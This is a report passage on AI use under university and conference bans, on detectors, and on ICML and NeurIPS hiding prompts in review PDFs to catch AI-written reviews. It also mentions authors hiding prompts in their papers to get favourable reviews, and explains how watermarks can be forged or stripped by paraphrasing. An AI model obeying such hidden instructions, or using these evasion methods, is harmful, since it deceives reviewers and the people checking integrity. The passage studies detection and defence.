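Many universities allow most of these uses, and Stephenson and Armstrong point out that some courses now encourage or require students to use AI, so the 94% is not a rate of rule-breaking. Including AI text directly comes closest to what most rules forbid, and the share of students who report doing it has risen from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% now. Some of these students may have had permission, though, and others may have included AI text without reporting it.

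Other surveys also report AI use without separating permitted use from forbidden use. Ansari cites a 2026 survey by the Digital Education Council in which 88% of students worldwide used AI. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025, revised December 2026) reports that 82.7% of students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, had used it in the autumn term of 2024.

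The share of British students who said a ban or discouragement by their institution makes them less likely to use AI for their studies fell from 31% in the 2025 survey to 21% in the 2026 survey. Fear of being accused of cheating remained the most common answer, but fell from 53% to 42%. Bans may deter students less than before, or fewer students may face one. The second explanation fits the rise in the share who feel encouraged by their institution to use AI, from 28% to 36%.

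The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied are better evidence on forbidden use, because the applicants had signed a statement that they used no generative AI. The detectors' results suggest that more than half of the 2025 applicants broke that promise, and some of the others may have hidden their AI use from the detectors.

The admissions office used no detector, so applicants had little reason to fear a penalty, and an AI essay can save hours of work. If applicants had weighed only the time saved against the risk of a penalty, nearly all of them would have used a chatbot, but 44% had no flagged essay. Some of them may have disguised the text or thought they wrote better without AI. That is unlikely to be true of all of them, so some probably kept their word because they had given it. People break promises in other settings too, including hundreds of reviewers at ICML.

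### What students say they would do under a ban

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) tested how a ban affects students' intentions to use ChatGPT. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 595 students at NHH, a leading Norwegian business school, read about an imaginary eight-week course on environmental policy. The descriptions differed in one randomly assigned sentence, which said that the professor either explicitly allowed or explicitly forbade ChatGPT during coursework. The students then rated how likely they were to use it throughout the course.

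In a simpler design, Contractor and Reyes asked Middlebury students how likely they were to use AI in a class under each of several policies, including a ban and unrestricted use. The percentages below come from an earlier version of their paper, and the newest version reports the same 39-point fall.

| Students who said they were likely to use AI | If allowed | If banned | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
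| Norway, men | 87.3% | 66.7% | 20.7 points |
| Norway, women | 82.8% | 45.6% | 37.2 points |
| Middlebury, all | 52.4% | 13.4% | 39 points |

Bans with no stated enforcement changed many answers in both places. The description that the Norwegian students read did not mention detectors or penalties. Whether it said the course would end in an in-person or a take-home exam made little difference to the results. If fear of detection had been the main reason to obey, the ban should have mattered less to students whose whole grade came from an in-person exam. The result fits Tyler's view of obedience better than Becker's, although students may have imagined penalties that the description left out.

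Male and female students in Norway planned to use ChatGPT about equally if the professor allowed it, but under a ban women's planned use was about 21 points lower than men's. Women with the highest admission grades responded most strongly to the ban, while men responded weakly at every grade level. The gap remained after Carvajal and colleagues adjusted for students' background, views and experience with AI. Women were more likely than men to consider ChatGPT a form of cheating, but this doesn't explain their stronger response. Only 55% of the students reported a valid admission grade, so the result for those with the highest grades is based on 328 people.

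It is unclear whether women at Middlebury also respond more strongly. The paper's earlier version reported a fall of 49.6 points for women, 40.1 for men and 37.8 for all students. Men and women made up over 95% of the sample, so the overall fall can't be that far below both of their figures, and the three numbers can't all come from the same calculation. In the newest version, Contractor and Reyes instead stress differences by race and field of study. The Norwegian experiment is the only good evidence here for a difference between men and women, and it covers one business school whose students use AI more than nearly all others in Norway.

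All of these results come from students' answers about hypothetical classes. Even in an anonymous survey, students may understate how often they would break a rule out of embarrassment. Carvajal and colleagues think embarrassment can't explain their results, because it would have to vary with both gender and grades. That is more plausible than they suggest, since a student who is proud of a good record may be less willing both to break a rule and to admit to it. In the Middlebury survey, each student rated all the policies side by side, which makes the contrast obvious and may lead students to exaggerate their response to a ban. Only about a quarter of the college's students answered that survey.

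In the earlier version of the Middlebury paper, students guessed on average that 43.5% of their peers use AI in classes that prohibit it, while 13.4% said they would probably do so themselves. People can describe forbidden behaviour more freely when it is someone else's. But the guesses may be wrong, since the students underestimated how many of their peers use AI for schoolwork in general, guessing 65.2% when the actual figure was 82.5%.

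Students can also break a ban because they don't know it applies, and penalties can't deter them in that case. In the newest version, 19.0% of the Middlebury students found the AI rules in their courses unclear.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Most studies of real restrictions concern countries rather than classes. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023 because of privacy concerns about OpenAI's use of personal data. The authority acted against the company, so people who got round the block had almost no risk of a penalty. In the formula, this kind of block lowers *b* by making the tool more trouble to use, but leaves the risk of a penalty near zero. School districts do the same when they filter chatbots on their own devices.

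Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They measured how much output changed from the Monday and Tuesday before the block to the Monday and Tuesday after it, and compared the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell in Italy by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other two countries, about half of its usual level of 2.4%. Over the next three working days, the difference was no longer significant.

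Kreitmeir and Raschky also collected daily figures on attempts to avoid Italy's block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, both rose significantly. The estimates compare Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries. They conclude that Italians quickly found ways round the block, and that their output fell while they were looking.

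It is plausible that programmers got round the block, but the evidence is thin. Releases are rare, and the three broader measures of programmers' activity did not change significantly. No measure changed significantly for programmers without an organisation. Nobody observed who was using ChatGPT, so output may have recovered because programmers went back to working without it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper, gives a reason to doubt that everyone got round the block. It notes that many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so workers may have used them mainly at home.

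According to *Beyond Code* (2025), the productivity of Italian developers fell by 8.7% immediately after the block, much less than releases did. Searches for VPNs returned to their earlier level once Italy lifted the block, which suggests that people were looking for a way to reach ChatGPT. But the search data cover all internet users in Italy and can't show how many succeeded.

### Scientists in countries without official access

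OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and at first people needed a phone number and an internet address in a permitted country to open an account. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) asked whether scientists in the excluded countries used it less. They had no record of who used ChatGPT, so they estimated use from the wording of abstracts in two large sets of preprints (papers posted online before journal publication), one covering biology and medicine and the other mainly computer science, mathematics and physics.

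The detector was a classifier trained on abstracts from before ChatGPT and ChatGPT-polished versions of the same abstracts. It picks up changes in word use, such as the sudden popularity of "delve". By August 2023, it labelled about 22.3% of preprints from China as ChatGPT-assisted, compared with 11.1% of those from countries with official access to ChatGPT. No major Chinese chatbot was open to the general public until the end of that month.

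The gap in use between countries with and without access to ChatGPT grew over time. In the first ten weeks after its release, the difference was not significant. Over the whole period to March 2024, use was higher in countries without access, by 7.9 percentage points in the biomedical preprints and 2.2 points in the others. Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective, and point to a quick trade in ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and proxy servers.

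A classifier that wrongly flagged Chinese authors more often could produce a false gap. Bao and colleagues checked for this on preprints from before ChatGPT, where flags are probably false positives. The classifier flagged 2.4% of the biomedical preprints from countries without access and 2.0% of those from countries with it. For other preprints, the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%. These errors are too small to explain the 11-point gap between China and countries with access.

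The larger problem is that abstracts reveal only some uses of ChatGPT. Scientists in China are likely to want help polishing their English, while scientists in the United States may use ChatGPT mainly to write code, which leaves no trace in an abstract. Higher demand in China could also hide a real effect of the restrictions, if Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT even more with official access. To test this, the team compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again no lower in countries without official access, but more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so this is largely a comparison between China and its neighbours.

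The study shows that a geographical restriction failed to keep ChatGPT use below the level in countries where it was available. This is weak evidence about a university ban, because Chinese scientists could pay to get round the restriction and it didn't threaten their papers, whereas a student who evades a university's rule risks a mark or a degree. Both the Italian and the Chinese cases also involve people with a strong professional reason to use ChatGPT, and scientists and programmers may be better than most at getting access.

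### Do people declare their AI use?

Limited evidence suggests that many students don't declare their AI use, even when the rules allow it if they do. One might expect more students to obey such a rule than a ban, because it asks less of them. Ansari classed 17 of the 55 policy documents as relying mainly on declarations, but found little research on whether students make them.

The one figure Ansari gives comes from a survey of 94 law students in Brazil, in which 71% said that they do not indicate in their work when they have used AI. Only about 65% reported using AI, so the 71% probably describes the users alone or includes students who had nothing to declare. It is also unclear whether these students had to declare AI use, so the figure is weak evidence about whether people obey a rule.

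Some students don't disclose their AI use because they don't know how. Only 31.4% of the Middlebury students knew how to cite AI properly. Requiring citation also lowered the share who said they would probably use AI, from 52.4% under unrestricted use to 40.9%. The students this deterred may not want to admit to using AI, or may find citing it too much trouble.

There is a hint of the same pattern in scientific publishing. Since August 2023, Elsevier has required authors to declare generative AI used in writing, and has suggested a wording. Bao and colleagues collected 70 papers with such a declaration from about 50 journals to test their classifier. They weren't trying to count every declaration, and some authors may have worded theirs differently, so the 70 papers don't measure compliance. But 70 is a small number for a publisher of Elsevier's size in a period when around one preprint in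 eight seemed to have had ChatGPT's help.

Declaration rules share the weakness of bans, in a milder form. An honest declaration may lead the marker to look harder or give a lower mark, while staying silent has no penalty unless someone can prove the use. People therefore have a reason to declare only if silence is risky or honesty brings some advantage. NeurIPS tried to create such a reason in 2026 by setting a stricter Pangram cut-off for authors who declared no AI use or declared nothing. Few universities could copy this, because so many have given up the detector it depends on.

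### Who pays for a weakly enforced ban?

Suppose a chatbot would save a student ten hours, and a penalty is as bad as losing 100 hours. An honest student spends the ten hours and has a 1% chance of a wrongful penalty, for an average loss of 11 hours. A student who hands in raw AI text has a 90% chance of a penalty and loses 90 hours on average. Disguising the text lowers the chance to 7.9% and the average loss to about eight hours, plus the time spent disguising it. The student who disguises the text therefore does better than the honest one if the disguise takes less than about three hours.

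The careless student's 90% chance of a penalty assumes a good detector and a university that punishes every flag. In this example, careless cheating leaves a student worse off on average than honesty only if that chance is above 11%. Many universities now have no detector, and the others mostly require additional evidence, so the real chance is often far lower than 90%. Imperial College London, which has more than 20,000 students, proved 12 AI cases in 2024–25. If only one student in a hundred had handed in forbidden AI text that year, its panels would have caught about 6% of them. But a student who loses a year's marks loses far more than 100 hours, so the few who are caught may bear a very large share of the total burden.

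Honest students are each harmed less, but there are many more of them. Some of the British students complained that classmates who used AI got better marks than they did. Others who didn't use AI said they avoided certain words in case these set off a detector. Stephenson and Armstrong collected these remarks from the 16% who thought AI had made their time at university worse, so the remarks illustrate the problems but don't establish how common they are. At Middlebury, students described a ban as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might prefer a class without AI but each person does better by secretly using it.

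If marks depend on how a student compares with the rest of the class, obeying the rule puts a student at a greater disadvantage with every classmate who breaks it. Honest students might then start breaking it too, one after another. The evidence for this is mixed. In Norway, students' estimates of how many peers used AI were among the best predictors of their own use, but people who use AI may just assume that others do too. In the British survey, only 14% named other students' use as a reason for their own.

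The experiment in Norway suggests that women with top grades would lose most from a ban that nobody enforces, because they planned to obey it while most men planned to keep using AI. In a companion experiment with 1,143 Norwegian managers, Carvajal and colleagues found that knowing how to use generative AI raised the ratings of female job candidates with top grades by 7.6%, and gave men no similar advantage. Students who avoid AI because of a ban could therefore also be at a disadvantage after they graduate. Ansari adds that women in the British surveys worry more than men about false accusations.

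Obeying also has benefits, which the formula leaves out if *b* counts only the hours saved. In a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils in Turkey, cited by Ansari, unguided access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by about 17%. A student who writes the essay alone may learn more, which may eventually help in an exam or a job. But in the meantime, the student who used the chatbot keeps getting better marks from markers who can't tell which essays were written with AI.

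## Can better detection make a ban enforceable?

To deter people who disguise their AI use, an institution has to catch them without accusing many honest people. In 2026 two machine-learning conferences tried to do this, and took more care over errors than most universities had. ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. This made false matches by chance nearly impossible but caught only careless reviewers. The position paper track at NeurIPS ran the detector Pangram on submissions. Pangram flagged a far larger share of the work it checked, but its scores could not show whether a paper's ideas were the authors' own.

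### ICML's hidden phrases

ICML reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A forbade any use of an LLM, while Policy B let reviewers use one to understand a paper and to polish their reviews. ICML assigned Policy A only to people who had asked for it or said they would accept either policy.

The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. In the paper's PDF they hid an instruction for any model to use both phrases in its review. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organisers then searched the reviews written under Policy A for each paper's two phrases. A person checked every match, because a reviewer who noticed the hidden text might have quoted the phrases to report it.

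The search found 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted these reviews and removed 51 people as reviewers because more than half of their reviews had matched. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that each paper's authors must nominate one, so that people who submit work also review the work of others. It also warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected, and ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. The rejections also penalized co-authors who may have had nothing to do with the reviews.

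### Why a false match is so unlikely

ICML took its method from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. One of them, Nihar Shah, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair. An ordinary detector has to assume something about how people write. Rao and colleagues avoid this by leaving the choice of phrase to chance. Suppose the dictionary has *W* phrases, the organisers draw one, and a human reviewer happens to use *k* of the phrases in a review. Because the draw has nothing to do with the reviewer,

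chance of a false match = *k* / *W*

This holds for any style of writing. To keep the chance low, the method ignores reviews that contain too many dictionary phrases.

When the organisers draw two phrases, *W* is the number of possible pairs, about 14.4 billion for 170,000 phrases. A reviewer who happened to use ten of the phrases would have used 45 of those pairs, so the chance of a false match would be about one in 320 million.

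A conference checks thousands of reviews, so it also needs to know the chance of getting any false match. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate, and it can't be higher than the sum of the chances for each review. ICML calculated it as 0.0001 for the reviews under Policy A, so if people wrote every review without AI, about one such conference in 10,000 would have a false match.

The usual way to control this rate is to divide the tolerated risk equally among the reviews, but that can make the test useless. With a 5% tolerance and 10,000 reviews, each review is allowed a risk of only one in 200,000. If the dictionary has 1,200 phrases, even a perfect match has a one-in-1,200 chance of occurring by coincidence, so the organisers could never flag anyone. Rao and colleagues instead count the dictionary phrases across all the reviews. If the total is too high, they drop the most common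 phrases and the reviews that contain the most of them. They look up which phrase belonged to which paper only after this step, so the choice of what to drop can't depend on who matched.

They tested this on 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021 and 28,028 from ICLR 2024, all of papers without hidden instructions, and added 100 AI reviews containing a planted phrase to each set. When the phrases were invented citations (a random surname and year, with 109,989 possibilities) and the allowed chance of any false match was 1%, the method found all 100 AI reviews in each set and wrongly flagged no others. Rare technical terms worked badly because the list had only 1,000 entries and more than 99% of the real reviews contained at least one of them, so the method could flag almost nothing within its limit on false matches.

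### What the hidden phrases miss

The 0.0001 covers only coincidence, not AI use that the method missed. ICML's organisers admit that the trick is easy to get round and that people knew about it for almost the whole review period. They think it may catch only some of the most careless reviewers, who give the PDF to a model and copy out the answer. Some models ignored the instruction up to a fifth of the time, so the method probably missed even a few of those reviewers, and the 795 reviews are a minimum.

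A method like this can still support a harsher penalty than a detector can, because honest reviewers run almost no risk of being wrongly punished. If an AI review saves ten hours and losing a paper is as bad as losing 500 hours, a 2% chance of getting caught is enough to make obeying the ban worthwhile. But reviewers who know about the trap can avoid it, so their chance of getting caught may be well below 2%.

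NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026, because its main conference forbids them to upload papers to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes some of the phrases, such as "The claims of the paper", which many reviewers might write without a chatbot. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which lets him see hidden text. Some authors have hidden instructions in their own papers to get favourable reviews, so when Auer found hidden text in one paper, he assumed its authors had cheated and initially rejected it. He withdrew his objection when he found hidden text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise papers for it, but reviewers who didn't ask may have penalised them.

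Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same, a match at NeurIPS would be much weaker evidence than one at ICML, because the calculation depends on a new random draw for each paper. The organisers declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

Auer also objects that setting a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review needs. Shah told The Transmitter that researchers had overwhelmingly supported ICML's approach because they were tired of reviews copied from chatbots. Both may be right about different people, and it helped ICML that its reviewers had agreed to the ban.

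### Pangram at NeurIPS

A hidden instruction works only if the organisers supply a document that people might give to a model. Reviewers receive such a document but authors don't, so the chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track had to judge finished papers. Before acting on Pangram's scores, NeurIPS compared them with scores for papers from other venues. One was FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. Its 2022 papers came out before ChatGPT.

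| Papers | Number | Scored 50% or more | Scored 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% |

The 2022 papers are the only group that certainly involved no chatbot. None of the 159 papers scored high, so Pangram's false positive rate is probably below 2%, and other tests on text from before ChatGPT suggest that it is much lower. The comparison with FAccT 2025 is weaker because those papers had been accepted, while the NeurIPS papers had only been submitted. Reviewers may have rejected many AI-written FAccT submissions before the accepted papers were tested.

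The comparison also used Pangram's standard windows, whereas the chairs based their decisions on 100-word windows. The shorter windows favour authors, but the chairs published no results for the 2022 papers using them.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected, no appeal |
| 80% or more | An author had several single-author submissions, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected, no appeal |
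| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected, no appeal |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors proved that they had followed the rule |

The chairs rejected 178 papers outright (18.4% of submissions) and demanded evidence from authors for another 123 (12.7%). The thresholds let some AI papers through. In the chairs' test, only seven of the ten ChatGPT papers scored 90% or more with the shorter windows, though all ten scored at least 70%.

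Some of the further conditions are better evidence than others. Submitting many single-author papers gives the chairs a reason for suspicion that doesn't depend on wording. But if the chairs rejected an author's other paper because of its Pangram score, the second score may only repeat a mistake in the first.

The 123 papers' authors had until 15 June, about two weeks, to supply their earlier drafts. The chairs acknowledged that authors who use AI heavily but responsibly often look the same as authors who break the rule. They thought it wrong for the research community to have to tell the two apart, so they put the burden on the authors. By contrast, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales says universities must prove misconduct.

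The different stakes partly justify this, since authors can send a rejected paper elsewhere, while a student may lose a year. But the rule had only required authors to declare their AI use and confirm that they had complied, not to keep old versions, so an author who had followed it might have had nothing to show. The chairs said they might accept other well-justified evidence. They announced this before the deadline, so their account doesn't include how many appeals succeeded.

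### Careful and careless authors

Critics of detection now object less to false positives on human writing. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, had argued that detectors were good only for estimating AI use across large numbers of texts. After rereading the research and talking to independent computer scientists, Requarth accepted that Pangram is quite accurate on text written entirely by a major model, but still doubts that the companies' own error rates hold in real-world use.

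A more basic objection would apply even to a perfect detector. On a statistics blog at Columbia University, Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, divides authors into three types. Type A authors do much of the writing themselves. Type B authors leave much of both the thinking and the writing to AI. Type C authors have their own ideas but get a model to write them up. A conference that cares about ideas would want to reject only type B. Pangram flags almost all papers by types B and C and almost none by type A, so if *p*_B and *p*_C are the shares of the two types among all authors,

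chance that a flagged paper is by a type B author ≈ *p*_B / (*p*_B + *p*_C)

The detector's error rates have dropped out of the formula, so making the detector more accurate wouldn't change the answer.

With 40% of authors in type B and 20% in type C, two-thirds of the flagged papers are careless. Whether to reject them all depends on how bad each mistake is. If rejecting a good paper is twice as bad as letting through a careless one, rejection makes sense only when the chance of carelessness is above two-thirds, so here rejecting and accepting are equally good choices. If type C makes up 25%, the chance falls to 62%, and the conference shouldn't reject on a flag alone. It also shouldn't if a wrong rejection is three times as bad, because the chance would then have to exceed 75%. Jessica chose these percentages for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

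The chairs could reply that type C authors broke the rule too, because it required people to write the text, wherever the ideas came from. On that view the rejections were correct, and Jessica's calculation is an argument about the rule itself. The argument is still serious, because the chairs justified the rule partly by the work that careless papers impose on reviewers. Jessica also expects authors to put effort into avoiding whatever detectors look for, which has nothing to do with good research, but thinks the flood of poor AI papers is the bigger threat for now.

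In 2026, ICLR tried to target carelessness directly. It used detectors only to choose papers for a closer look, and acted only if the researchers who oversee the reviewing found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. This protects careful authors from a wrong flag, but it takes expert time and misses careless papers without an obvious error.

### A limit on every detector

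In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved that the difference between human and AI writing limits how well any detector can perform. They measure this difference by the total variation distance, *TV*, which is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a human text belongs to the set and the chance that an AI text does. *TV* is 0 if people and the model write the same texts equally often, and 1 if their texts never overlap.

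The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the gap between its true and false positive rates can't be larger than *TV*:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + *TV*

A common overall measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Applying the inequality at every false positive rate from 0 to 1 and adding up the results gives

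AUROC ≤ 1/2 + *TV* − *TV*²/2

| *TV* | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The result holds for any two sources of text, including one person and a model trained to imitate that person. It assumes a single text from one of two fixed sources and doesn't establish how large *TV* is. Sadasivan and colleagues expected *TV* to shrink as models improved, citing simulations and estimates.

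Later tests of detectors can check that expectation because, by the same inequality, a detector's results set a minimum for *TV*. If a detector catches 93% of AI texts and flags almost no human ones, *TV* must be at least about 0.93. Pangram did about that well on GPT-5's abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests. Muse-Glimmer's abstracts mostly got past Pangram, but the detector trained on all 23 models caught two-thirds of them with 1% false positives, so *TV* must be at least about 0.66 even for that model. So far, at least for undisguised text, the theoretical limit has mattered less than the limits of actual detectors.

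### Longer texts and more of them

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is much looser for someone who has many texts to judge. A small difference that is invisible in one text builds up over many, just as a slightly biased coin gives itself away after enough tosses. Unless people and the model write identically, *TV* between two large enough collections gets as close to 1 as anyone likes. The number of texts needed grows in proportion to

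(1/*TV*²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

When the total variation distance (*TV*) between human and AI text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above about 0.6 on a single text. Reaching 0.95 would take hundreds of texts, up to a constant factor, and halving *TV* would quadruple that number. For a social media account that may be a bot, for example, hundreds of posts are easy to collect. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) adds that joining unrelated posts by one author into a longer text helps.

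This helps universities less, because a student may submit only a few essays in a course. The student may also write one essay alone and get the next from a chatbot, whereas the simplest version of the argument assumes independent texts that all come from the same source. The argument also compares the model with human writers in general, so a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could look guiltier with every essay.

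### Students who write like a chatbot

Differences between students set a separate limit, according to Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. A marker usually doesn't know how a particular student writes, and some students may write in a way that is close to AI text even if most don't. If a share *s* of students are within a distance *d* of the model's writing, then for any detector

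average false positive rate ≥ *s* × (true positive rate − *d*)

Suppose that the writing of 10% of students is within a distance of 0.05 of AI writing. Any detector that catches 80% of AI essays, however good it is, must then wrongly flag at least 7.5% of human essays on average. A university might also promise every student, not just the average one, a false positive rate of at most 1%. If the student who writes most like the model is at a distance of 0.05, no detector can keep that promise and catch more than 6% of AI essays.

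The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on how many students write that much like a chatbot. Garland calls the numbers illustrations and says that nobody has measured the real ones. The paper's main evidence that they are plausible is the 2023 TOEFL study, which better detectors have since made outdated. It also treats the overall distance between human and AI writing as the maximum for any individual student, but its appendix shows that the average distance of a group's members is at least as large as the group's distance.

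The formula also gives an upper limit on how common such students could be. Pangram's false positive rate on the older admissions essays was at most 0.1%. If it catches 90% of unaltered AI essays of that kind, at most about one in 850 of the older essays came from a writer within 0.05 of the model. That is far below 10%, although the applicants to one graduate programme are less varied than the students of a whole university.

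The second result is harder to dismiss, because some students may be at risk even when the average is low. Garland recommends testing a detector on known human writing before using it, separately for each first language, subject, year and type of task. People and models have little room to differ in a 500-word summary of an assigned article, so a detector that works on personal essays may fail on summaries.

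### Why planted marks escape these limits

Both limits concern differences that already exist between human and AI writing, whereas a planted mark adds a new one. At ICML, most models put both phrases into a review more than 80% of the time, while people almost never did, so *TV* was at least about 0.8 for reviews that came straight from such a model, however human the prose sounded. Because the phrases are random, the gap is equally wide for every reviewer, including one who writes like a chatbot.

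ICML's mark works only if the model reads it and follows it, and the reviewer leaves the output unedited. Pangram can attempt to classify any sufficiently long text, no matter who supplied the assignment. ICML's method produces almost no false accusations because it flags only reviews that contain the phrases, so it misses everyone who avoids them.

Planted marks also suit a complete ban better than a rule that allows some AI use. Under Policy A, the two phrases showed that a reviewer had used a model, which was enough for a breach. Under Policy B, a reviewer could legitimately give the paper to a model for an explanation, and a stray phrase from that explanation might end up in the review. ICML acted only on reviews under Policy A, so it has not solved the problem that Saha and colleagues identified with rules that allow only polishing.

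Students who notice an odd request hidden in an assignment might follow it in good faith, because an assignment is a set of instructions to them. At ICML, the hidden instruction had no place in a reviewer's task, and a person still checked each match.

### Watermarks from AI companies

AI companies can plant a mark in everything their models write, so that detection no longer depends on the user copying a particular document. In the best-known scheme, which Sadasivan and colleagues describe, a secret formula uses the previous token at each step to sort the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list. The model chooses more often from the green list, and readers notice nothing. Anyone with the formula can later check a text for the mark by counting its green tokens.

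If each list contains half the vocabulary, a person who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token passage. More than 130 would occur by chance in only about one in 100,000 such passages. The scheme caught 99.8% of AI text with 1% false positives when its developers compared it with human news articles. As at ICML, the secret choice protects honest writers, because their style is unrelated to the lists.

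Watermarking protects against chance matches but not deliberate forgery. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that someone can learn a watermark's pattern by querying the model many times, then write a text that the company's tool would wrongly attribute to AI. Rewriting a text also weakens its watermark. When another model repeatedly paraphrased watermarked passages of about 300 tokens, the share detected fell from 99.3% to 9.7%.

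A watermark also requires cooperation from every major provider, since people who want to avoid it can switch to a model without one. A company that is the only one to add a watermark may lose those customers. Models that people download and run themselves are a harder case, because the user controls the software that would add the mark.

When AI companies last stated their positions, far from all of them had agreed to watermark their text. In 2024, Google said it had started to watermark text from its Gemini chatbot with a system called SynthID, while OpenAI said it had developed a text watermark but was still considering whether to use it. Laws that require companies to mark AI output could lead more of them to add watermarks. Until they do, a text without a watermark may have come from a person or from any model that doesn't add one.

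Even a watermark in every model would not solve the main problem for universities that allow AI polishing, which is telling whose argument an essay contains. When a student asks a model to fix an essay's grammar, the model writes out the whole text again with the watermark in it, so the watermark would show only that a model produced the final wording.

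## What did universities put in place of detection, and does it work?

A university that switches off its detector usually keeps its rules about AI, but students can then ignore those rules in work they do at home without much risk. *Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) distinguishes two responses. A discursive change, such as printing "no AI" on an essay assignment, alters only what the university tells students, so it depends on "student awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance", in the definition that Duke Kunshan University quotes. A structural change, such as moving the essay into a supervised room, alters the task itself so that the rule holds whatever the student decides.

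Structural changes also avoid the need to prove misconduct. If students must explain their work aloud for part of the mark, a student who can't do so gets a low mark.

### Traffic lights and the AI Assessment Scale

Many universities label assignments with traffic lights. Red forbids AI, amber allows some uses and green allows it freely. Corbin and colleagues object that these schemes copy the look of traffic lights without the enforcement behind them. A driver who runs a red light may hit another car or get a fine, but a student who ignores a red label on a take-home essay risks little. They call this an "enforcement illusion", the phrase Hanelie Adendorff of Stellenbosch University used about detectors.

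The AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins, Leon Furze and colleagues published in 2024, has five levels instead of three colours. The table uses the level names from their revised version and adds a column showing what would stop a student from using more AI than each level allows.

| Level | What students may do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Work without AI in a controlled environment | Supervision |
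| AI planning | Brainstorm, outline and do early research with AI | Only the instruction |
| AI collaboration | Draft and refine with AI, then evaluate and modify the result | Only the instruction |
| Full AI | Use AI throughout | There is no limit to enforce |
| AI exploration | Use AI creatively to solve new problems | There is no limit to enforce |

The AI planning and AI collaboration categories are hard to enforce. Nobody can tell from a finished essay whether the student stopped using AI after the outline, and nobody can watch a student evaluate a chatbot's paragraph. Jisc (2025), which runs digital services for British universities and colleges, reproduces a rule of this kind and then asks how anyone can ensure integrity under it. Such schemes are still common, with 31 of the 55 policy documents in Ansari's sample defining named categories of AI use.

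The Norwegian experiment with a one-sentence ban suggests that instructions have some effect. Honest students need to know where the limit is, and a panel can hardly punish someone for breaking a rule nobody explained. Western Carolina University's *Rethinking Assignment Design in the Age of GenAI* (2026) accepts the criticism of traffic lights and scales but calls them helpful first steps. But when marks depend on an instruction, students who obey it lose out to those who don't, so instructions are safer for practice work than for work that decides a degree.

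### England's regulator recommends secure assessment

The Office for Students (OfS), which regulates universities in England, mostly favoured structural change in November 2026. From June to September, it and Advance HE, a charity that works to improve university teaching, had studied how universities were handling AI. Over 300 people took part in their round tables, workshops and interviews, 91 of whom were students or represented students. The participants came from at least 127 institutions, according to McVitty's *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* (2026). The study also included an online survey, according to the Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026).

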